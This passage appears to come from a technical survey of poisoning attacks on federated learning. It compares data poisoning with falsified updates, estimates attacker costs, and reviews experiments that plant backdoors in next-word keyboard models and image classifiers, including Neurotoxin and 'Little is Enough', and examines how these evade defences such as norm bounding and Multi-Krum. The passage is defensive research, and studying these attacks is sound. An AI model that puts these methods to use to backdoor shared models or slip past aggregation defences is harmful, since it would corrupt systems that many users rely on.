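Such an attacker might also use the released model, which makes suggestions on a phone, as a stand-in for the one in training. The two differ, and the release may be months old, but the attack in *Witches' Brew* worked with a stand-in that the attacker had trained independently, and a model that the same company trained for the same task could be a closer match. Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that querying the released model gives an attacker no insight, because it differs from the one in training, is therefore too strong. The released model would probably be a poor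 match early in a run that starts from random weights and a better one towards the end.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that even an attacker who can only poison data knows the global model's parameters, architecture and outputs, because these are easy to infer. This is plausible where every client receives each new version to use, but Gboard's users don't receive every intermediate model from a training run. It is more reasonable to assume that an attacker among them has an outdated copy of the model than that they have full knowledge or none.

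The second half assumes that an attacker who sees the model can also send a false update. That may not be true in a system like Sentinel. For example, a hospital employee might be able to edit the labels and read the model, while attested software computes the update. To falsify the update, the employee would have to defeat the attestation, but changing the labels requires only their normal access. Adaptive data poisoning is therefore the strongest attack available to them.

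An attacker could also divide the work, using a few broken phones to capture the model while people with unmodified phones type text fitted to it. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that an attacker would need a very large number of broken phones to see the model in most rounds, but the attacker might not need to see it that often. Given the figures from the Japanese Gboard run, and assuming phones were selected uniformly, about 550 broken phones would together have received the model once every ten rounds on average, or roughly every three hours. Those phones would still have had to pass attestation, and the typists would have had to change their text before their own phones were selected.

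In some systems, an attacker can therefore adapt its poisoned data between rounds, but this requires an unusual combination of access. Google's newer system prevents this during a run because phones neither receive the model nor compute updates. In other systems, whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how much damage the adapted data can do without a falsified update.

### What an attack costs and who might pay

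Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways to build a large group of compromised phones. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and root them, or rent a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The attacker could also compromise a popular app, or a software component that many apps share, and use unpatched security flaws to take over the phones that run it.

At $25 each, the roughly 60,000 phones needed for a 95% chance of being in every round of the Japanese run would cost $1.5 million. The 1,200 needed for the European Portuguese model would cost $30,000. Neither figure includes electricity, internet connections or labour.

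Keeping the group working could cost more than the phones. The attacker has to evade anti-malware software and Android's own abuse checks. Google also changes the app and its training tasks often, so Shejwalkar and colleagues expect the attacker to need skilled engineers to work out each change and update the malicious code. An attacker who only wanted to poison data could avoid most of this by leaving the phones unmodified, but would have to produce a lot of typing.

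Because of these costs, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients but to control the updates of only 0.01%. For an app with a billion installations, that is 1 million and 100,000 phones, respectively. These limits are estimates based on earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not counts of real attacks. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* allows 5% and 1%, or 50 million and 10 million phones for the same app. Those shares are more plausible in a federation with a few hundred clients.

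The attacker also needs a reason to choose this target. A company might want a competitor's product to work slightly worse, and Shejwalkar and colleagues think a loss of a few percentage points could matter. But they point out that someone who controls thousands of phones could use them to steal passwords, commit bank or advertising fraud, or demand ransoms. Engineers who can compromise an app could make it give bad suggestions directly, without involving the shared model. An insider able to compromise more than a tenth of an app's users could probably take over the training server as well.

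This reasoning is most convincing for attacks that only lower accuracy. The restaurant backdoor that Sun and colleagues describe would advertise a business to every user of the keyboard, including millions whose phones the attacker could never reach. An attacker with that goal has more reason to poison the shared model, and might be able to do it with a content farm instead of a botnet.

### Looking for a real case

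There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a federated learning system in real use. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) covers healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. Its abstract says the paper combines documented incidents, academic research and industry reports, but it doesn't name an incident.

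Surveys of machine learning practitioners show that poisoning happens elsewhere, though few report it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and two described poisoning. One gave few details. The other said that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work. These employees had continuing access to the data, so they could change their labels whenever they liked without breaking into anything.

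A third practitioner described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware far too common in the training data, and the new model performed worse than the old one. An operator of a federated system, who can't look at the data, would find it much harder to tell an accident from an attack.

Practitioners who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. Others doubted that anyone would be motivated to try. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey of 271 practitioners, in which 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data and 7% said the data was publicly accessible. The paper concludes that researchers often assume attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the data.

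Neither survey was about federated learning, where the answers would probably differ. A federated system can't keep outsiders away from the training data, because participants supply it. The doubts about motive still apply, and so does the criticism of research that lets the attacker alter a large share of the data.

Incident databases are of limited help. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, contained 1,366 separate incidents in March 2026. Contributors fill in many optional fields inconsistently, so a search for a technical cause can miss relevant cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns of reporting bias in such collections and describes another database that counts an event as an incident only if it becomes public.

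An attack on federated learning could easily stay out of public view. In the system Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the server combines updates in memory without logging individual ones, so investigators would have no record of what each phone sent. Secure aggregation can hide individual updates even while the round is running. Of the nine industry platforms Chen and colleagues reviewed, seven offered no explicit protection against poisoning, and an operator without such protection may get no warning of an attack.

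The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent attacks that cause obvious failures, since users or journalists would probably have noticed some of them. But it is only weak evidence against attacks that lower a model's accuracy by a point or two, or that plant a backdoor few people trigger. Even the organisers of the glioblastoma project, who knew every site, didn't notice Site 48's faulty outlines until training had finished.

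## Can poisoned data alone do what a falsified update does?

An attacker who falsifies an update can send any list of numbers of the right length. With poisoned data alone, the attacker has to find examples that make the genuine training software produce a harmful update, and for some updates no such examples exist.

In the one-number model, local training moves the model halfway towards the value that best fits the client's data. When the model was at 10, the attacker who wanted to replace it sent an update of −20. To get that update from genuine training, the attacker would need data best fit by −30. If the app accepts only values between 0 and 24, the lowest update that any data can produce is −5.

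Bouaziz and colleagues describe the same limit for neural networks. Their image classifier has about 1.6 million weights, so a gradient is a list of 1.6 million numbers, and an attacker who falsifies it can choose every one. A poisoned image gives the attacker only 3,072 numbers to adjust (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each) and a choice of label. Changing the image changes the gradient, but only within a thin slice of all possible gradients. The slice becomes thinner still if the image has to be valid, with every colour value between 0 and 255:

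$$\text{gradients from valid images} \;\subseteq\; \text{gradients from any inputs} \;\subseteq\; \text{all gradients}$$

Several poisoned images give the attacker more freedom than one, because training averages their gradients. The gradients that images can produce also change as the weights change, so an image that does harm now may do little a hundred steps later.

An attack could still do damage, because the attacker only needs to produce a harmful gradient, not every possible gradient. Theoretical results are clear for simple models, but experimental results for neural networks are mixed.

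### When the two attacks are equivalent

Suppose the attacker in the one-number model wants the model to settle at 8, while the nine honest clients' data fit 12. With the model at 8, each honest client sends +2, or 18 in total, so the attacker has to send −18 in every round to hold it there. Data that fit −28 would produce that update, because −18 is half the distance from 8 to −28. If the attacker trains on such data from the start, without ever changing the data or falsifying an update, the model moves from 10 to 9, then to 8.5, and settles at 8.

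Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved a general version of this. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user keeps a model of their own and also contributes to a global one. Training looks for the models that minimise

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) \;+\; \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

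Here $\theta_n$ is user $n$'s model, $D_n$ is that user's data and $\rho$ is the global model. The left-hand sum measures how badly each model fits its user's data, and the right-hand sum penalises models that differ from the global one. A very large $\lambda$ makes all the models nearly identical, which gives ordinary federated learning.

Under the theorem, an attacker can drive the global model to a chosen target with falsified updates exactly when some poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. There are several conditions:

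- The measure of error must be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training can't get stuck in a separate valley.
- The server's learning rate must stay constant.
- The falsified updates must settle down to a fixed value.
- Any user who supplies enough consistent data must end up with a personal model close to the one that generated the labels.

Farhadkhani and colleagues call the last condition local PAC* learning, and proved that linear regression and logistic regression meet it.

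The proof follows the same steps as the example. If the falsified updates settle at $g$ and the global model settles at the target $\rho^*$, the attacker can calculate a fixed personal model that would produce $g$ at that point:

$$\theta_{\text{attack}} = \rho^* - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

This corresponds to −28. The attacker then uses $\theta_{\text{attack}}$ to label a large amount of data, and local PAC* learning ensures that genuine training on those data produces a model close to $\theta_{\text{attack}}$. Conversely, falsified updates can do anything poisoned data can, because training on poisoned data is one way to produce harmful updates.

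Farhadkhani and colleagues ran an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which an attacker tried to make the global model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each. In the version of the attack that uses falsified updates, the attacker estimates the honest users' total contribution from the last change in the global model, then sends the update that would move the model to the target. The researchers converted this attack into a poisoned dataset of 2,000 images, which was enough to make the model relabel the digits completely.

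They needed fewer images because they used ones that were ambiguous to $\theta_{\text{attack}}$, which give the most information about its boundaries between digits. But these images contained colour values that no real image could have. A version restricted to valid values worked equally well but needed many more images.

For linear regression, one poisoned example can in theory do what a falsified update does. But the size of its input grows in proportion to the number of users, $N$, and the size of its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a simple check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can instead use examples of normal size, but the number needed grows in proportion to $N^2$, which is on the order of a trillion examples for a million phones. The equivalence is therefore much more worrying for a small federation than for a keyboard app.

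The influence of a large dataset also depends on how the system weights data. Farhadkhani and colleagues add up the error over all of a user's examples, so a user with more data has more influence over their own model. In another test, they replaced the squared distance in the formula with the plain distance, which limits how strongly any one user can pull on the global model, and the attack using falsified updates failed. Norm bounding limits each user's influence in a similar way.

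The theorem generally doesn't cover deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so many different sets of weights are equally good and the data can't determine a unique one. The theorem does cover a network whose layers are all frozen except the last, but the attacker still has to create inputs that produce particular values inside the network, which may not be easy.

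The theorem's poisoned dataset is fixed, so under these conditions an attacker can't improve the final result by adapting the data during training. Preparing the data is harder, because the value of $g$ depends on the honest users' data. The attacker has to run the falsified attack first or rehearse it on similar data. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that keep the model from converging, such as sending ever larger updates.

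### What changes when the server filters updates

The 2022 theorem assumes the server adds up the users' contributions without filtering them. Two later papers compare the attacks when the server uses a more robust aggregation rule.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against falsified updates is excessive if the real threat is poisoned data. They measured how far the trained model's error on the honest clients' data ends up above the lowest possible error. With $f$ corrupted clients out of $n$, no training method of the usual kind can guarantee an excess smaller than roughly

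$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

even if those clients only poison their data. The term $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from one another, and $\mu$ how steeply the error rises away from its minimum. They then proved that an existing defence keeps the excess to the same order against falsified updates. In that defence, each client smooths its gradients over time, and the server discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging.

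A server can't always distinguish poisoned data from unusual data. If one hospital in ten sends very different updates, it may have been attacked, or it may treat different patients. The server risks excluding legitimate data if it ignores the hospital, and letting an attack through if it accepts its updates. An attacker can exploit this uncertainty using only well-chosen data, which can stay the same throughout training.

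The same paper compares an attacker who controls all the data at a tenth of the clients with one who corrupts a tenth of the data at every client. The first does more harm when clients' data differ a lot, because the damage grows with the differences between clients. The damage from the second depends only on the variation within each client's data. By this measure, an insider at one of ten very different hospitals is more dangerous than an outsider who corrupts a tenth of the records at each of them.

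These results concern error on the training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found that falsified updates can do more damage to a model's performance on new data than poisoned data can. They measured how much the finished model can change when someone replaces a single honest training example. A model very sensitive to individual examples may do well on the training data but badly on new data.

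They proved that poisoned data add an amount proportional to $f/(n-f)$ to this sensitivity. When at least a third of the clients are corrupt, falsified updates can add an amount proportional to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. With five attackers among 15 clients, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1, and with seven attackers they equal about 0.9 and 2.6.

The proof uses an aggregation rule that averages the group of $n-f$ updates with the smallest spread. Suppose $f=5$ of the $n=15$ clients are attackers, and let $C$ be the largest gradient that valid data can produce. Five honest clients send $C$ and the other five send $-C$. If the attackers send $2C$, the tightest group of ten consists of the attackers and the honest clients at $C$, so the server discards the updates at $-C$ and gets an average of $1.5C$. Attackers who could only poison data could also make the server discard those updates by sending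 $C$, but the average would be only $C$.

Boudou and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Poisoned data can't produce a gradient larger than $C$, and their data poisoner must choose its dataset before training, whereas an attacker who falsifies updates can react to what the honest clients send. They did not test a data poisoner who can adapt during training, but it still couldn't exceed $C$, so adapting could close only part of the gap when nearly half the clients are corrupt. A server that discarded every update larger than $C$ would block this particular falsified-update attack.

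Researchers don't yet know whether the gap grows in the same way when fewer than a third of the clients are corrupt. In simulations with 15 clients, falsified updates still did substantially more harm than poisoned data at these smaller shares. But even one client in 15 is a far larger share than an attacker is likely to control among millions of phones, and it is hard to imagine a third of the hospitals in a project colluding.

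Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a client show cryptographically that its update came from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. If this worked at scale, an attacker who could otherwise falsify updates would be limited to static data poisoning.

### Choosing each example as training goes on

*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) gave an attacker more control over timing. Participants contribute data in turn, and the attacker sees what has been shared so far before choosing what to send next. The attack works on any kind of model, including neural networks, and against any defence built into the training.

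The attacker wants the finished model to have some bad property, such as getting one particular loan application wrong. Without an attack, this would happen with probability $\mu$, because training depends partly on which examples the participants happen to contribute. An attacker who controls $k$ of the $m$ participants can raise the probability to about

$$\mu^{\,1 - pk/m}$$

The number $p$, between 0 and 1, limits how far each corrupted contribution can depart from what an honest participant would send. When $p = 1$, the attacker has full control of those contributions.

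On a corrupted participant's turn, the attacker draws an ordinary, correctly labelled example and simulates the rest of training with randomly drawn data. If the simulated model has the bad property, the attacker contributes the example. If not, the attacker draws another example and repeats the simulation. Each contribution looks normal, but together they steer training towards the bad result.

This table applies the formula to a bad result that would otherwise happen 1% of the time, with $p = 1$.

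| Share of participants the attacker controls | Probability of the bad result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.005% |
| 2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 10% |

An attacker can achieve these figures against any system, and attacks designed for a particular system can do much better. But the guaranteed gain is small for an attacker with a realistic share of the phones, and it is of little use for planting a backdoor. If honest training would produce the chosen backdoor once in a trillion runs, an attacker with a tenth of the participants is guaranteed to raise that only to about 16 in a trillion.

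The attack would also take a great deal of computation. If the bad result happens 1% of the time, the attacker needs about 100 simulated training runs to find the first suitable example. The simulations require data like every other participant's, though not their actual examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing it with cryptography, where researchers give an imaginary attacker anything that might leak. That is a sensible way to test whether a system is secure in principle, but the result is weak evidence that an attacker would have the resources to do this in practice.

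### Turning a harmful gradient into images

Bouaziz and colleagues tested neural networks directly. In earlier experiments, the attacker usually remade falsified gradients at every step but prepared poisoned data only once, so it was unclear whether the data or the timing accounted for the difference in results. Bouaziz and colleagues let both kinds of attacker remake their attack at every training step. The attacker knows the current weights and how the trainer combines gradients. It can't see the honest images in the current batch, but it has a separate collection of similar ones.

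At each step, the attacker first works out a harmful gradient and then looks for images that produce it. The search adapts a technique from privacy research called gradient inversion, which reconstructs someone's training image from the gradient it produced. Unlike in gradient inversion, the attacker doesn't know whether a matching image exists, because the harmful gradient didn't come from an image.

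They tried three kinds of harmful gradient. One reverses the average gradient, so that training makes the model worse. Another turns it at a right angle to the honest direction, so that training stalls. The third, called "Little is Enough", hides within the normal variation between honest gradients. The attacker calculates the average gradient $g_{\text{clean}}$ of its own clean images and the standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight, then adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

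$$\lVert\, g_{\text{poison}} - (g_{\text{clean}} - z\sigma)\,\rVert^2$$

Here $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the average gradient of the poisoned images, and $z$ sets how far the poison departs from the honest average. The attacker picks the value of $z$ that should shift the combined gradient the most, then gradually changes the pixels to reduce the difference, resetting any out-of-range colour value to the nearest valid one. Each step the trainer takes changes the weights, so the attacker has to repeat the search.

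*Witches' Brew* also matched gradients, but only to make the victim misclassify one picture. Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to make the whole model useless.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, so random guessing is about 10% accurate. Most experiments trained a small network for 50 epochs. The trainer used either SGD, which moves the weights directly along the combined gradient, or Adam, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. Poison percentages are shares of each batch.

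| Training method | Falsified gradients | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with averaging | About 10% accuracy with 1% poison, for all three attacks | With 1% poison, Little is Enough made three of four runs diverge, and the other attacks slowed training slightly at most |
| Adam with averaging | About 10% accuracy with 1% poison, for all three attacks | Slower training and somewhat lower accuracy |
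| SGD with Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% poison | Little is Enough cut the best accuracy to 42% with 1% poison and 15% with 5% | Little is Enough caused a drastic loss with 5% poison |

These runs diverged, meaning that the weights moved further and further from useful values, even though every poisoned image was valid. This is the strongest evidence that data alone can ruin a neural network. But the damage was smaller when the trainer kept the version of the model that had scored best before the collapse.

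The two attacks differed most with Adam. With 1% poison, falsified gradients reduced accuracy to chance, while poisoned images left the best accuracy above 66%, compared with 67.1% without an attack. Even when a fifth of each batch was poison, the Little is Enough images reduced the best accuracy only to 62.1%, though training reached that level at epoch 22 instead of epoch 4. With the images designed to reverse training, the best accuracy was 61.2%, at epoch 34. Such delays could be expensive for a large model, but the finished model would still work.

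Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam's rescaling keeps the weights from diverging as abruptly as they can with SGD. Falsified gradients can work without this divergence because they can completely reverse the direction of training, which the poisoned images apparently couldn't do.

Multi-Krum stopped the cruder attacks as long as the poison stayed within the 10% it was set to tolerate. With 5% poison, it almost never selected the images designed to reverse training, but it selected the Little is Enough images about 91% of the time. The selected images did not always do serious damage, and Multi-Krum generally made the model more robust, though slightly less accurate.

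It took more poison to harm vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Bouaziz and colleagues trained them with Adam, as is usual. Little is Enough only slowed their training, but enough images designed to reverse or stall training could make them useless.

Restricting the images also weakened the attack. It worked best when the attacker could use any numbers in place of pixel values, less well with valid images, and worst when each poisoned image had to stay very close to a real one. Checking that inputs look realistic would therefore give an operator some protection, but in federated learning that check would have to run on the client's device.

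Bouaziz and colleagues found that poisoned data can cause the same kinds of damage as falsified gradients, up to making the model useless, but does so less often. Their networks were small, and they ran each experiment only four times, partly because the search for images takes so much computation.

### From single batches to federated rounds

In these experiments, the attacker poisoned part of one batch, and the trainer immediately took one step. This differs from a normal round of federated learning, in which a client usually takes many steps on its own data and reports their sum.

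This makes a chosen update harder to reproduce. The attacker would need images that bring the client's copy of the model to the intended weights after all the local steps, even though the weights change at each step and the software may shuffle the images. But the attacker can poison all the client's data, so no clean images counteract the poison until the server combines the updates. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model and the number of local steps.

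Extra local training steps don't remove the limit. In the one-number model, they bring the client's copy closer to the value that fits its data, but never past it. If the model is at 10 and valid data can't go below 0, no amount of local training can produce an update below −10, which is half the size of the falsified −20.

Clients' updates would also vary less if all the clients had similar data, because each update averages over many images. Little is Enough takes advantage of the large variation between the gradients of individual images. With less variation, the attacker could alter an update less before it stood out.

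Poison in 1% of every batch is also a demanding assumption for an attack on phones. In a cohort of 6,500 phones, it would correspond to 65 poisoned phones of average weight in every round. An attacker with 0.1% of all phones would have 6.5 per round on average.

Norm bounding might help, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not test it. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) studied a related defence in centralised training, against poison prepared in advance. They found that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, and in different directions. Limiting the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise halved the accuracy lost to randomly changed labels. The defence also stopped an attack that used a single poisoned image to make the model misclassify a chosen target.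 It did little against the strongest attack on overall accuracy, an attack that Hong and colleagues considered unrealistic.

Those attackers had not designed their poison to produce normal-looking gradients like those from the Little is Enough images. In federated learning, the server would also limit the length of a client's whole update, so the client's other data could mask a harmful example.

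The attack of Bouaziz and colleagues is most relevant to someone like the hospital employee in the earlier example, who can see the current model and change the training data but can't falsify the update. Even that employee couldn't fully copy the attack, because it involved making new images for every training step. The employee could change the data at most once per round, before the local steps began, which would have allowed 73 changes in the glioblastoma project. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open how well the attack would work if the attacker could renew the poison only a limited number of times.

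## How much does attacking every round add to attacking now and then?

When an attacker misses a round, only honest clients change the model, and their updates usually undo some of the earlier poison. The next attack builds on what is left if it comes soon enough; otherwise the attacker has to start again.

### Fading and accumulation

Suppose one attack moves the model a distance $p$ away from where honest training would have taken it, and each round of honest training leaves a share $r$ of that distance. If $d_t$ is the distance after round $t$, a round with an attack gives

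$$d_{t+1} = r\,d_t + p$$

and a round without one gives $d_{t+1} = r\,d_t$. A single attack therefore fades from $p$ to $rp$, then to $r^2p$, and so on. If the attacker pushes in the same direction in every round, the distance grows until honest training removes as much as each attack adds. That happens at $p/(1-r)$.

The table shows the results for $p = 1$. In the earlier one-number model, a round with only honest clients halves the distance, so $r = 0.5$.

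| Share left after each round ($r$) | Attack in every round | Attack in every tenth round | Single attack, ten rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Between 0.002 and 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | Between 0.59 and 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | Between 9.6 and 10.5 | 0.90 |

In every row, attacking one round in ten has, on average, a tenth of the effect of attacking every round. If damage were proportional to distance, each attack would do the same damage regardless of spacing. But a backdoor usually has a threshold, because a keyboard suggests the attacker's word only once that word scores higher than the alternatives. If the threshold is a distance of 5 and $r = 0.9$, an attacker who attacks every round reaches it in seven rounds, while one who attacks every tenth round never reaches it. With $r = 0.99$, both reach it, but the attacker who attacks every round does so in round 6, and the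 other does so in round 61, with its seventh attack.

A real network has millions of weights and no single value of $r$. How fast poison fades depends on what the attacker is teaching the model, how far training has progressed and what data the honest clients hold.

### What one falsified update can do

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that an attacker might need only one round. They trained an image classifier with 100 clients, 10 of them in each round, and a next-word model on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of them in each round. One backdoor made the classifier label cars in front of a striped wall as birds, and another made the word model suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

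A single client sent one falsified update, scaled up 100 times so that averaging would not dilute it. The model immediately gave the attacker's answer to almost all backdoor inputs, and this share gradually declined as honest training continued. When the client poisoned only its data, one round was not enough to plant the backdoor.

They also let attackers take part whenever the server happened to select them, and measured average backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. For the classifier, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well by falsifying updates as one with 20% did by poisoning data. With 10 clients per round, the first attacker averaged one falsified update every ten rounds, while the second averaged two updates trained on poisoned data every round.

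The gap was wider for the word model. Falsified updates reached 50% average accuracy with about eight compromised users, one of whom would be selected about once in 100 rounds. For data poisoning, the paper gives a figure of 400 users in one place, which means one poisoned dataset every second round, and 2.5% of users (about 2,000) in another, which means two or three every round. In these tests, an attacker who couldn't falsify updates had to participate much more often.

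The single update worked because nothing limited its length. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues clipped updates and added noise, as in differentially private training, the attack still worked if the attacker had at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. An attacker with fewer clients has to spread the attack over many rounds.

Sun and colleagues tested this a year later on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In one test, one malicious client sent a falsified update every round, which is the average if the attacker controls 3.3% of the writers (about 113). In another, one did so every ten rounds, the average for 0.33% (about 11). Success depended heavily on the fraction of writers the attacker controlled and declined once it fell below 1%.

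In a comparison at the same average rate of attack, regular attacks worked only slightly better than random selection. This fits the calculation above, in which the average effect depends on the number of attacks. It also means that an experiment with one attacker in every round is unrealistic more because of the attacker's share of the clients than because the attacks are regular.

A strict enough norm bound stopped even the attacker who took part in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but a bound of 3 did, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. In the formula, the bound made $p$ too small for constant repetition to make up for.

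However, those attackers planned each round separately, and Sun and colleagues suggested that an attacker who expected several chances might find a better strategy. The target was also difficult, because many honest people write 7s and their updates keep correcting the mistake.

### Mislabelled data and the last few rounds

Poison that contradicts common honest data can fade very quickly. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, with attackers who changed only labels, for instance from "dog" to "cat". The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and ran for 200 rounds. Each round used 5 of the 50 clients, and normally 5 of the 50 were malicious.

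When the poisoning stopped at round 75, the model soon recovered and ended up about as good as an unattacked one, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to get there. When the poisoning instead began at round 75, the model's recall for the attacked class (the share of those images it labelled correctly) swung sharply from round to round. Recall could fall by 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, and rise by as much when the number dropped again.

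The result therefore depended mainly on which clients took part in the last round. If at least one of them was malicious, final recall was 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if none were. With 5 malicious clients in 50, the chance that the last round includes at least one is about 42%. For this attack, poisoning the earlier rounds added little, and an attacker who knew when training would end could have skipped them.

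Tolpegin and colleagues also tested making attackers more available than honest clients. Recall fell by more than 20 points in some cases, and they concluded that attackers should be as available as possible in late rounds. But each of the five places in a round had a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious client, so three or four of the five clients were typically malicious. The test therefore shows the effect of a malicious majority more than the effect of availability. When attackers made up less than 10% of all clients, extra availability made little difference.

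The small cohorts also exaggerate the swings. One client in a cohort of five has 20% of the weight, whereas one phone in a Gboard cohort of 6,500 has about 0.015%. An operator can also test the model before releasing it and go back to an earlier version if the last round made it worse. That is harder if the damage is small or affects only one class.

A second advantage of late attacks is that their backdoors last longer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same word backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors from the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early in training, honest clients all train the model on the same common patterns, so their combined update is large and overwrites the backdoor. Later, their updates mostly reflect individual quirks and cancel one another out. In the calculation, $r$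 moves closer to 1 as the model settles, so an attacker in the later rounds can go longer between attacks.

### Inputs and weights that honest clients leave alone

In the 2018 experiments, backdoors that used common phrases faded faster than those that used unusual ones. Even one of the weaker backdoors, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", survived for more than 20 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues thought common phrases faded faster because honest users were more likely to have them in their own data and so to overwrite the backdoor.

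In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) based their attack on this difference. They chose inputs that almost no honest client would have, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", or positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled "negative". Their digit experiment used the same numbers of writers as Sun and colleagues, 3,383 in total and 30 per round, but they took their 7s from old Swedish church records.

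The tested attack frequencies ranged from every round to one round in 100. Less frequent attacks planted the backdoor more slowly, but it still took hold if training went on long enough. The calculation predicts this when $r$ is close to 1, because almost nothing fades between attacks.

Data poisoning also worked with one attack every ten rounds. Mislabelled images of planes alone planted the backdoor despite norm bounding, apparently by adding a small part of it each time. Krum and Multi-Krum blocked these images, but poisoned data got past Multi-Krum in the tweet experiment. Data poisoning failed in a single round in 2018, but that doesn't show that it fails over many rounds.

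The attack weakened when honest clients had the same inputs with correct labels, though it was still fairly strong when they held half of those inputs. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor therefore has to accept that it will affect few users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and worry mainly about harm to small groups. The restaurant backdoor from the first section would need a phrase common enough to be worth advertising on, but honest users' updates would keep correcting the model's response to such a phrase.

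In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to get around this limit by putting the backdoor into weights that honest clients rarely change, so that even a common phrase can serve as the trigger. They measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until backdoor accuracy falls below 50%.

Their main test used norm bounding and trained a next-word model on Reddit posts from 8,000 devices, with 10 devices in each round. One attacker took part in every round for a fixed period and then left. The ranges cover three sets of trigger phrases.

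| Rounds attacked in a row | Lifespan with the ordinary attack | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 to 18 rounds | 54 to 70 rounds |
| 60 | 18 to 63 rounds | 105 to 147 rounds |
| 80 | 44 to 124 rounds | 123 to 235 rounds |
| 100 | 55 to 159 rounds | 173 to 235 rounds |

With the ordinary attack, poisoning 100 rounds instead of 40 made the backdoor last five to nine times as long. A threshold in the strength needed for full accuracy would explain this. Forty rounds was the fewest that brought the attack to full accuracy, so the backdoor was probably only just strong enough at that point. The extra rounds would have strengthened it further, so honest training would have needed longer to weaken it below the threshold.

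In another test, Zhang and colleagues had the attacker take part in every second round, apparently spreading the same 40 attacks over 80 rounds. The backdoor's lifespan fell by about a third with the ordinary attack, from 17 rounds to 11, and by about a quarter with Neurotoxin, from 70 to 51. This is the clearest measurement of what attacking every round adds when the number of attacks stays the same, and it suggests a real but not decisive advantage.

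How long a backdoor lasted also depended on the task. With 100 devices per round and 150 attacks, the lifespans were 56 and 154 rounds. Backdoors lasted longer in GPT-2, a larger language model, than in the small one. In one test on handwritten digits with rare inputs, the Neurotoxin backdoor still worked after thousands of rounds.

### Fewer than ten chances

Those results assume that the attacker can take part dozens of times in quick succession. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Neurotoxin without that assumption. In its simulation, the server selected 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, and attacks were possible only in the first 50 rounds, so the server would select a single malicious client five times on average during that period.

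Under these conditions, Neurotoxin worked on fewer than 1% of test images, even with plain averaging. With ten malicious clients, about one per round, it worked on 63.5% with plain averaging and about 3% with a moderate norm bound. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference from the original result to how often the attacker took part, since the original attacker had participated in 40 rounds in a row and theirs in fewer than ten.

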